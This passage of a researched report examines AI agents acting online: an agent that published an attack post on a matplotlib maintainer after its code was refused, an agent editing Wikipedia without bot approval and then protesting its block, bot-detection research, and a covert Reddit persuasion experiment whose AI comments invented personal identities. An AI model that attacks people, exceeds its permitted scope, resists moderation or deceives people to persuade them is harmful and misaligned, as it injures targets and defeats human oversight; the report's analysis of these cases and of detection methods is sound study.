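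The simpler version of the story persisted anyway. IQ.wiki's page *Andy Ayrey* says Truth Terminal generates content "without human involvement", but it also quotes Ayrey's own summary from October 21, 2024, which says the meme passed from the two chatting AIs to the new model through a joke research paper he wrote.

### MJ Rathbun and the refused code

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is the first in Scott Shambaugh's series of posts about the incident. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python that has about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project a surge of poor contributions, so its maintainers required that a person be able to show they understood any new code.

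In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small pull request to make matplotlib faster. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in its profile, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the pull request, noting that the issue was for human contributors.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log of what came next, reports a 36% speedup, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. After the refusal, the agent searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, a step headed "Research the target" in its commands, and found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted another.

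Shambaugh had left the issue as an exercise for beginners, whom the maintainers hoped to teach and keep, so the comparison between 25% and 36% is less damning than it sounds. He had found the possible speedup himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having.

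But that later decision can't explain the refusal. The agent was right that Shambaugh had rejected its code because of who submitted it, without a technical review. It had no comparable evidence for its claims about his motives, and Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent soon posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

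Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. Fewer sided with the agent where people had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. This is the impression of the person the agent accused, not a count, but it is plausible because the accusation took a minute to read, while the reason for reserving an easy task for beginners was in a long technical thread.

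On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that a chatbot had made them up because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. The site withdrew the article, and its editor-in-chief acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that the site later dismissed its senior AI reporter over the episode.

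One invented quotation had Shambaugh saying that agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". He believed something close to that, so the claim may have been sound even though the attribution was false. Readers who had seen his blog would also have taken the article for a second interview with him, but it added no new testimony. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more careful about the original post, calling Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and warning that people were overhyping such systems.

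### What Rathbun's operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, they ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

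The operator said they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines make sense only if a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator wrote that it "should act more professional". They gave no reason for leaving the agent running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes them apologizing "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

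The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained instructions to have strong opinions and call things out, along with the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole." Misspellings in some lines suggest that a person typed them, while others read like a model's work. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

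Those lines may have come from Moltbook, although the large-scale studies found little sign that agents there influenced one another. Only a dated history of the file would settle where the lines came from.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. For the last possibility, he cited Li's estimate as showing that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. Li's timing test can't support a claim that strong.

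Shambaugh's best physical evidence is the account's activity record, which shows that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. No person types for 59 hours, so this is strong evidence against a human impostor. It does much less to distinguish between the other two explanations because one short instruction would hardly show in the record, as with Lewis's fast-posting agents. The odds of 75 to 20 therefore have to rest on other evidence.

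Some of that evidence comes only from the operator, who had a reason to play down their part. The agent's later behavior is more useful evidence, because it apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to troll. A cryptocurrency token named RATHBUN appeared an hour or two after the story went viral, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists probably made it. The operator's story is more likely true than not, though a person who could rewrite the blog could also have invented the file and the messages.

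If the operator told the truth, the agent posted the attack autonomously, without being asked. But a person had still chosen much of the setup under which it acted. The agent had standing orders to blog about its work on GitHub, its personality file included an instruction to push back, and the operator had declined to check its replies.

| Question | When the attack appeared | What came later |
|---|---|---|
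| Who wrote the words? | An account that called itself an AI agent | Strong evidence that a model wrote them; only the operator's word that nobody asked for them |
| On whose behalf? | Unknown | An anonymous person running an experiment |
| How many parties? | Apparently one agent | One operator, using models from several companies |
| Was it true? | GitHub confirmed why Shambaugh closed the request; nothing supported the motives | Maintainers judged the speedup not worth keeping |

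### Tom and the Wikipedia editors

Tom's account, TomWikiAssist, began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. It created articles related to AI safety and forecasting, including one on Long Bets that The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls a competent summary. Volunteers who review new articles recognized the style as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. Tom then admitted that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and added a notice to its user page.

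The next day, in *Being Flagged*, Tom (2026) called the warning a reasonable response. Tom argued that disclosure lets people check work "knowing what generated it", which is separate from whether the edits are correct. Tom made its own disclosure only after reviewers had spotted the account, so readers of the first articles didn't have that information.

Tom's editing broke Wikipedia's rules despite the disclosure. Wikipedia already barred people from using language models to generate new articles from scratch, and it required approval for bots, which Tom had not sought. ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for breaking the bot rule. Another editor had posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude, and the agent had stopped responding.

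English Wikipedia adopted a stricter policy on March 20, after the block, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. Some headlines nevertheless tied the block to this policy, which prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* lists two exemptions, for suggested copyedits to an editor's own writing and for help with translation. Neither would have covered an agent creating articles. The policy restricts generated text regardless of who submits it, so an editor doesn't have to prove that a machine acted alone.

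Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked on Tom's talk page what the account had been for. Tom answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the refusal string again, this time without effect. Tom then wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of using the slur "clanker", and asked uninvolved editors to file it on its behalf. Administrators revoked Tom's access to the talk page.

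In *The Interrogation*, a post dated March 12, Tom (2026) accepted that the block was fair but objected that editors then barely mentioned the edits and instead asked who ran the account. Lebleu had asked whether "Bryan" had told Tom to edit Wikipedia or Tom had decided to. Tom called this a question about agency, not policy. Lewis quotes the post's central argument, that Wikipedia's policies "assume a person" who persists over time and can be reasoned with. The Wikipedian points out that the post left out the conduct complaint.

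Tom's description of the rules is largely accurate. A block or a warning is meant to change the future behavior of somebody who remembers it. But this makes Lebleu's question a policy question after all. Whether or not Tom is "real", if the agent can't remember a warning and act on it, editors need to know who can, and whether that person will run the agent again under another name.

The editors had also been discussing agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered them. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, so rules written for fast bots might never catch it. One editor said it didn't matter whether Tom was a genuine agent, because there was "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" if a human was pretending to be one. That is sensible for protecting articles,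 since a bad edit needs the same repair either way.

Other operators could see that Tom's openness had worked against it. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was ignoring warnings and editing through residential internet connections that hide an account's origin. It never argued its case, and editors blocked it too.

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, operated Tom, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). AI-Radar's *The "Tom" Case* summarizes him as saying that he first told Tom to contribute to articles it found "interesting" and later let it run more independently. He called the ban an overreaction. He also said that Tom wrote its blog posts autonomously, although he may have "suggested" some topics. Particle.news reports that the Wikipedia episode might have been one of those topics.

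If so, *The Interrogation* was a human-prompted post, even if Jacobs wrote none of it. This affects how to read a passage near the top of 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, where Tom lists its articles and says "I chose them." The model may well have picked the titles, but Jacobs had picked Wikipedia and told the agent to follow its interests, and then perhaps proposed that it write about the result.

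In early March, once Tom had admitted it, readers knew that software had written the edits, and they could check the cited sources themselves. They had only an unconfirmed name for the operator, which the agent had supplied, and they learned about his instructions and his possible suggestion weeks later. There appears to have been one agent and one owner throughout. It is harder to say on whose behalf Tom edited. Jacobs has described no commercial purpose, but one of the articles was about Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training Claude. A human editor with that sort of connection to a subject would normally have to declare it.

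### Evidence about models or about their owners

Truth Terminal is the weakest evidence of what an unattended model does, because a person was choosing its posts during at least part of its rise. MJ Rathbun is the strongest of the three cases. Shambaugh compares it with Anthropic's tests, in which models facing shutdown threatened to expose an affair. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because blackmail requires a threat and a demand, and Rathbun published without either. Still, a model seems to have researched a named person and tried to shame him in public, probably without being told to.

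The personality file only partly explains the attack. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how such a file would lead to such a post, but he also points out that it is tame and has none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It includes an instruction that should have prevented the attack and several that encouraged it, but contains no rule for which takes priority, so the outcome depended on the model. The episode is therefore evidence of how a model behaves under loose, combative instructions, and not just of one owner's carelessness, though it is too narrow to be evidence about AI in general.

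Tom turned to the language of mistreatment a month after Rathbun did, but it is doubtful that the two cases are independent. If they were, the tendency would probably come from the models, since the agents had different owners. The technology press had covered Rathbun's story widely in February, so Jacobs could have known that an agent's grievance would attract readers, and Tom could have come across the story online. The Wikipedian also reports that an editor searched the public record of Tom's code and found that the operator had changed it between the two uses of the refusal string, which suggests that a person was working on the agent during the same days that it was complaining.

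Lewis, by contrast, uses the protest to introduce her argument that agents can describe their own circumstances and reason from them, with no person or inner self behind the word "I". The passage supports that argument whether or not Jacobs suggested the subject, but it can't show that an agent would complain about Wikipedia's rules if its owner had never brought them up.

None of this shows how often agents respond to a refusal with an attack. Shambaugh wrote that the software behind such agents was on hundreds of thousands of computers, and polite responses to refused contributions don't make the news. A researcher could get a better estimate by giving copies of an agent the same refusal many times, changing the model in some runs and one line of SOUL.md in others, and counting the attacks. Rathbun's operator rotated the models, so even that case doesn't cleanly link an attack to one model.

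Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to the people such posts target, which is surely right for someone in his position. It matters more for prevention. If the operator's account is true, requiring the agent to ask its owner before publishing could have stopped the post, but the operator had waived that check by telling it "you respond, dont ask me". The requirement would have achieved nothing if the operator ordered the attack.

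## Detecting automated and coordinated accounts

People knew, or soon learned, that Truth Terminal, MJ Rathbun and Tom were AI agents, but readers can only guess about most accounts. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reading Reddit posts that praised Codex, his company's coding tool. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'* quotes his reaction, "I assume it's all fake/bots," although he knew that Codex was growing fast and that the trend was real. He added that talk about AI on Twitter and Reddit "feels very fake" in a way it hadn't a year or two earlier.

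Altman separated whether the praise was deserved from who had written it. But his suspicion can't be checked, because he named no accounts and gave no rule for classifying them, so nobody can count how often he would be wrong. He also thought that people were starting to talk like AI, as Lake (2025) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*. If they are, a post that sounds like a machine is weaker evidence that a machine wrote it.

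A detection test applies a stated rule to particular accounts and has two known error rates, one for the bots it misses and one for the people it wrongly flags. Researchers have built two kinds of test. The first classifies each account separately, using its profile, timing, text and contacts. The second compares accounts to find groups that behave too much alike.

### Botometer and its false positives

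Botometer, from Indiana University, was for years the standard tool for judging whether an individual Twitter account was a bot. Its developers trained a random forest on accounts already labeled "bot" or "human", of which they had collected 88,008 by 2019. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by applying a series of simple tests. Botometer's trees could use more than 1,000 features, including the account's age, how often it tweeted, the parts of speech and emotional tone of its tweets, and the pattern of who retweeted whom. Botometer gave each account a score from 0 to 5, and many researchers counted anything above 2.5 as a bot.

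Anyone with a Twitter account could use the Botometer website for free, as *Social Bots* (2023) explains, and academics adopted the tool widely. A Google Scholar search in May 2022 for "Botometer" or its earlier name, "BotOrNot", returned 1,720 results.

That search was part of a hostile review by Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They ran Botometer on accounts whose owners were known to be human. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added those members to the training data as examples of humans. In May 2019 Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and it classified 60.7% of the bots in Botwiki, a public collection, as human.

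Other tests had better results. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes an independent evaluation in which an early version caught over 90% of the accounts in most bot datasets, though fewer when the type of bot was unfamiliar. The two sets of results are compatible, because the proportion of bots a tool catches doesn't measure how many people it wrongly flags. A tool can catch nearly every spam bot and still flag a lot of journalists.

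### Why most flagged accounts can be human

A detector with modest error rates can still flag more people than bots. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are automated, and a detector catches 90% of the automated accounts but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It flags 450 bots and 475 of the 9,500 people, so only 48.6% of the flagged accounts are bots.

The result depends heavily on how common bots are to begin with. The same detector does very well in a laboratory test where half the accounts are bots, and very badly where bots are rare:

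| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 48.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

The number of flagged accounts is also a bad estimate of the number of bots. In the main example, a researcher would report that 9.25% of accounts are bots when the truth is 5%. Gallwitz and Kreil call this way of measuring circular because a sensible cutoff for the score depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. A researcher who expects many bots will pick a low cutoff and therefore flag more accounts as bots.

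There is a way out of the circle if somebody knows the error rates. Subtract the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divide by the difference between the two rates:

(0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

This recovers the true bot share of 5%, but only if the error rates are right for the population being studied. Botometer's false-positive rate for members of Congress went from 47% to 0.4% in about a year. If the researcher knows only that the detector catches 90% of bots, a flagged share of 9.25% is consistent with a true share anywhere from zero to about 10%.

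An earlier study had used Botometer to estimate that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same cutoff of 3.8, they classified 270,572 of 521,991 followers (51.8%) as bots. Doubting this result, they sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th one and examined those 109 accounts by hand. None was a social bot, which they defined as an automated account that poses as a person to sway opinion.

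Their conclusion that Botometer studies had found only false positives is slightly too strong. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,300 of the flagged followers. A hand check can also mistake a convincing bot for a human. Still, a method that yields 9.9% at one time and 51.8% at another can't support a claim about German politics.

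Botometer no longer scores live accounts. It depended on data from Twitter, which ended free access for researchers in 2023. Its successor, Botometer X, is in archival mode and returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to a June 2024 notice on the page of its software package, *botometer*. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the catalog entry in Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, so to score an account opened in 2026 they would first have to get its data from X.

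### Benchmarks that one question can solve

The published accuracy of bot detectors looks much better than Botometer's record on Nobel laureates. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They tried to separate bots from people in standard collections of labeled Twitter accounts, using decision trees of at most four levels, which a person can read at a glance.

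On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used bot-detection datasets, a single yes/no question was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". Accounts that had were human, because the people in the dataset came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter and had all been tweeting about earthquakes. A deep neural network had achieved nearly perfect accuracy on the same data, but that doesn't show that it had learned anything about bots.

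In another dataset, a test that checked only whether an account was verified came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy. The collectors had started from well-known verified users and automatically labeled every verified account as human.

Detectors that learn these shortcuts often do little better than guessing on a new collection of accounts, which suggests that the shortcuts don't reflect something general about bots. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine collections and tested them on the tenth, rotating through all ten. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of people correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. Seven of the ten tests scored between 0.52 and 0.62. The other three scored between 0.77 and 0.84, but they used test collections that shared accounts with the training collections or that researchers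 had assembled in a similar way.

### The fox8 botnet

All those collections predate ChatGPT. The first well-documented network of accounts that appeared to use it was discovered because its operator was careless. When ChatGPT refuses a forbidden request, its reply often includes the words "as an AI language model", and some of the bots had tweeted these refusals.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. The phrase was weak evidence of automation, since 76 of the 100 accounts they examined by hand probably belonged to people sharing or discussing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the rest repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which copied articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer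 collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to those websites and named the network fox8, after one of the sites.

The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies and posted a believable mixture of tweets, replies and retweets, and many were more than seven years old. Botometer detected almost none of them. Yang and Menczer doubted that even an expert could easily identify one of the accounts by looking at that account alone. People also failed to spot the AI accounts in a later undisclosed experiment on Reddit.

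The fox8 accounts were easier to recognize as a group than individually. On average, each followed about 13 others in the network and had about 13 followers there, with little variation, whereas follower counts among people are very uneven. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for pairs of other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase. Yang and Menczer had used the shared websites to select the accounts, so those websites can't count as separate evidence of coordination, but the follows and replies can.

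Yang and Menczer also tried to find more such bots with a detector, offered by OpenAI at the time, that scored how likely a passage was to come from a language model. Averaged over an account's tweets, the score separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human accounts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and 1 is perfect.) They then ran the detector on 1,986 randomly sampled Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above the cutoff.

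This real sample has the base-rate problem. The researchers took their cutoff from a test in which half of the accounts were bots and applied it to a site where they believed such bots were rare.

### Results from 2026

Yang and Menczer's dataset, fox8-23, which contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 human accounts, has become a benchmark for bot detectors. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on it so far, with 98.46% of the test accounts classified correctly. Its detector combines profile details, the sequence of tweets, replies and retweets, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written. It also reached 97.50% accuracy on BotSim-24, a dataset in which researchers simulated bots driven by language models.

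The published rates imply that the detector missed three of the 228 bots in a fox8-23 test set and wrongly flagged four of the 228 people. If the same rates held for the 10,000 accounts with 500 bots, it would flag about 493 bots and 167 people, so three in four flagged accounts would be bots. If only 100 of the accounts were bots, it would flag 99 bots and 174 people. On BotSim-24, the figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of people, close to the rate in the worked example.

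Those rates probably wouldn't hold elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues gave their detector only profile details, it did as well on fox8-23 as it had with all its information, and better on BotSim-24, at 99%. With only the tweets, it scored 82% and 80% respectively. Recognizing machine-written text therefore contributed little to the high scores. The fox8 bots came from one network whose profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency, while the dataset's human accounts came from four collections made years before ChatGPT. Any profile detail that differs between those sources could separate the two groups, much as "earthquake" did.

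Wang and colleagues added to the problem by dividing the accounts at random into training and test sets, which puts members of the same botnet in both. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling inflates scores on standard bot benchmarks and that detectors often fail as the bots' personas change. A harder test would be to train a detector on some botnets and try it on a different one.

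Text detectors have a similar weakness. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained several detectors on ChatGPT's answers in one collection of questions, then tested them on text from five open models. It measured the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Within the original collection, one detector scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five models. On answers from a different collection, another scored between 0.499 and 0.607. Changing the kind of writing lowered scores more than changing the model. Posts on X are shorter than these answers and differ from them more than the two collections differ from each other.

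### Fingerprinting the software

Every visit to a website leaves technical traces, which give the site's operator evidence that readers lack. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites and sent six web agents to them, including OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent. A web agent is an AI agent that works through a browser, clicking and filling in forms as a person would. The researchers also sent older automation tools and visited the sites themselves, recording 1,383 visits in total in January and February 2026.

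Each visit left three kinds of evidence. The IP address shows which network the visitor came from. The opening message of an encrypted (TLS) connection varies with the software that sends it. Once a page loads, a script can read browser details such as screen size and permissions. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which tool made each visit, or whether a person did, and repeated the test ten times.

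| Evidence used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| TLS message | 45.4% |
| IP and TLS together | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All three layers | 99.3% |

Agents running on their makers' servers were easy to recognize from network evidence, since each company sets up its machines alike. An agent on its owner's laptop shares the owner's internet connection and often their browser, so the classifier needed browser details to detect it. Some agents offer a "stealth" mode, but it often made them easier to detect.

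A platform that can identify an agent may still fail to stop it. OpenClaw got past every defense in the study, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to admit only people. Proof-of-person schemes require evidence that a human holds the account, rather than trying to detect agents.

The 99.3% is a strong result for these tools on these machines, but it can't be used to predict how many ordinary visitors a site would wrongly flag. All the human visits came from two Linux laptops that also ran the local agents, and the test visits came from the same machines as the training visits. A public site gets visits from phones, old tablets and office networks. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other systems, and several of the agents changed noticeably during the study.

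Browser fingerprinting has further limits on social platforms. Moltbook's agents post through the site's API, so they have no browser to fingerprint. When an agent does use a browser, the traces identify the product but not its owner or its instructions. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of network traffic and the way an agent interacts with the page, but these signals are also meant to tell one agent product from another. A perfect fingerprint of MJ Rathbun would have shown that an agent posted the attack, but not whether the operator ordered it.

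### Accounts that behave too much alike

Comparing accounts with one another avoids some of these difficulties, because it doesn't require a theory of what a bot looks like. It assumes that genuine users are somewhat unique in their online behavior, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes. A researcher picks a kind of behavior, such as the links an account shares or the minutes at which it posts, and measures how similar every pair of accounts is. The researcher then connects pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and inspects the clusters that form. This approach suits Fox8 well, because its accounts can look normal individually while behaving very similarly as a group, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026).

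Base rates matter here too, because ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs. If one in 100,000 unrelated pairs crosses the threshold by coincidence, the researcher still gets about 500 false connections. One matching pair is therefore weak evidence, and a dense cluster of accounts that match in several ways is much stronger.

Unconnected people also do similar things at the same moment, for instance when they react to the same news. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls it essential to separate intentional coordination from spontaneous collective behavior. This is harder with agents, because a similarity test would probably match those that share a model and a default personality file. The match would be accurate even if their owners had never met and no one had organized them.

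Language models have also weakened the oldest signal of coordination, repeated text. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compares covert political campaigns from 2016 and 2024. Much of the 2016 activity was mass retweeting. The 2024 posts had similar meanings but shared little wording, which is consistent with the use of language models. The difference doesn't prove that language models were used, because much else about the platforms and campaigns changed in those eight years.

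Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform are coordinated, so they usually can't measure how much a detector misses. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by adding invented campaigns, with messages written by a language model, to 1.07 million messages collected from 195 public Telegram channels. About a fifth of the collected messages concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Iran and Israel. Detectors that rely on identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked on crude campaigns and failed on more varied ones. A method that compares meaning across languages found campaigns that posted heavily but missed quiet ones.

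Its mistakes also fell more heavily on channels with some political views than on others, so a platform that acted on the results automatically would unintentionally silence one side more often. For detectors that judge single accounts, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) warns that false positives can fall disproportionately on people who don't speak English or who use minority dialects, and recommends that a person review each flag before anyone acts on it.

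Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted the same kinds of campaigns in a simulated Telegram where language models wrote everything. Every detector failed there, because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones and a campaign no longer stood out. This failure is relevant to agent-only forums. On Moltbook, a public forum where language models write much of the text, more than a third of early messages were exact copies of others, so similar wording is poor evidence that two accounts have the same owner.

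### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

Moltbook offers a good case for the group approach, based more on timing and choice of target than on words. Li's timing test sorted accounts one at a time, but Li also looked at who had written the comments. In the first sample of 405,707 comments, four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 131,399, or 32.4%.

Comment timing is enough to show that software ran these four accounts. Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8% appeared on a single day, February 5. If the rest followed the same pattern, EnronEnjoyer posted its 46,074 comments at a rate of about one every two seconds for 24 hours. It is harder to tell whether one operator was behind all four accounts.

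Li's main evidence is that at least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Of these gaps, 75.6% were under a minute.

A 12-second gap is suspicious if unrelated accounts would usually arrive much further apart. The four accounts tended to comment on new posts, on average about 12 minutes after publication. Suppose two unrelated accounts each arrived at random with that average delay, following an exponential distribution, the usual model for random arrivals. The median gap between them would be 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 minutes, and only 8% of gaps would be under a minute. The observed gaps are far shorter, so the accounts almost certainly did not arrive independently.

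But these accounts could have acted in sync without sharing an owner. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. Scripts that watched for new posts and replied to whatever appeared would produce this pattern. Two strangers running such scripts would often reach the same post within seconds of each other.

The shared date is also striking, because the four had posted only 256 timestamped comments between them on earlier days. *MoltGraph* (2026), which tracked Moltbook's agents over time, found that 98.33% of the coordinated episodes it detected lasted less than a day, so a one-day burst fits the usual pattern of coordination on the site. However, another account, ClaudeOpenBot, posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours on February 5. If it belonged to somebody else, the date may partly reflect an opportunity open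 to everyone, such as the lack of a limit on how fast accounts could comment. ClaudeOpenBot would also be a useful control. If its comments came as close to those of the four as theirs did to each other, the 12-second gap would be the result of watching the same list.

The text of the comments seems to be evidence against a single operator. Li measured how similar in meaning each account's comments were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The four accounts averaged 0.157, compared with a baseline of 0.258 for other accounts, so their comments were more varied than usual. Li therefore suggests that the accounts had several operators, or that one scheme deliberately varied its text.

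Another of Li's figures weakens that objection. Comments from different accounts in the group of four had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as the 0.157 for comments from the same account. If four people had each set up a bot with its own persona or prompt, we would expect each bot's comments to resemble one another more than they resembled the other bots' comments. A single source feeding all four accounts would produce no such difference. This isn't proof, because comments take much of their content from the posts they answer, and the accounts answered thousands of different posts. The varied text rules out one repeated template but is only weak evidence against a single owner.

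After February 5 the four accounts almost stopped commenting, and their share of comments fell to 0.5%. Li links this to an intervention by Moltbook. If Moltbook blocked them, stopping together is not further evidence of a common owner, because the site would also have blocked four unrelated accounts for flooding it in the same way.

Altogether, it looks more likely than not that the same person or group controlled the four accounts. The operation may also have included other accounts. In Li's full collection of 447,043 comments, 39% have no author name, so they can't be included in any comparison of accounts. The four accounts wrote nearly half of the comments that do have a name.

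Moltbook could probably tell from its own records whether one operator ran all four agents. The records should show which X account claimed each agent and might show the network address each comment came from. A shared account or address would be strong evidence of a single operator, but four different X accounts would prove little, since many owners seem to have claimed extra agents through spare accounts.

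## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit and the evidence on changed beliefs

Platform records can't show whether an account's posts changed anyone's mind, even if they identify who runs it. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure this by secretly running AI accounts on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. They used r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who reconsiders or modifies their opinion because of a reply can award its author a public mark called a delta. The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on April 26.

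### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted that reply after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The researchers counted a comment as successful if it earned a delta.

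| Condition | What the models worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post, plus guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

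The researchers concluded that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They placed the personalized replies in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters and wrote that this was approaching thresholds "that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". However, profiling people added little, and the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% could be due to chance.

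Many of the replies relied on invented personal histories. AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces the moderators' announcement, which lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to code an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The model classified 42.9% of the comments as making a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession or a formative experience, and about three-quarters as appealing to outside sources such as laws or research.

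Counts of the comments vary. The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts, but the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments, and The Decoder reports 1,783.

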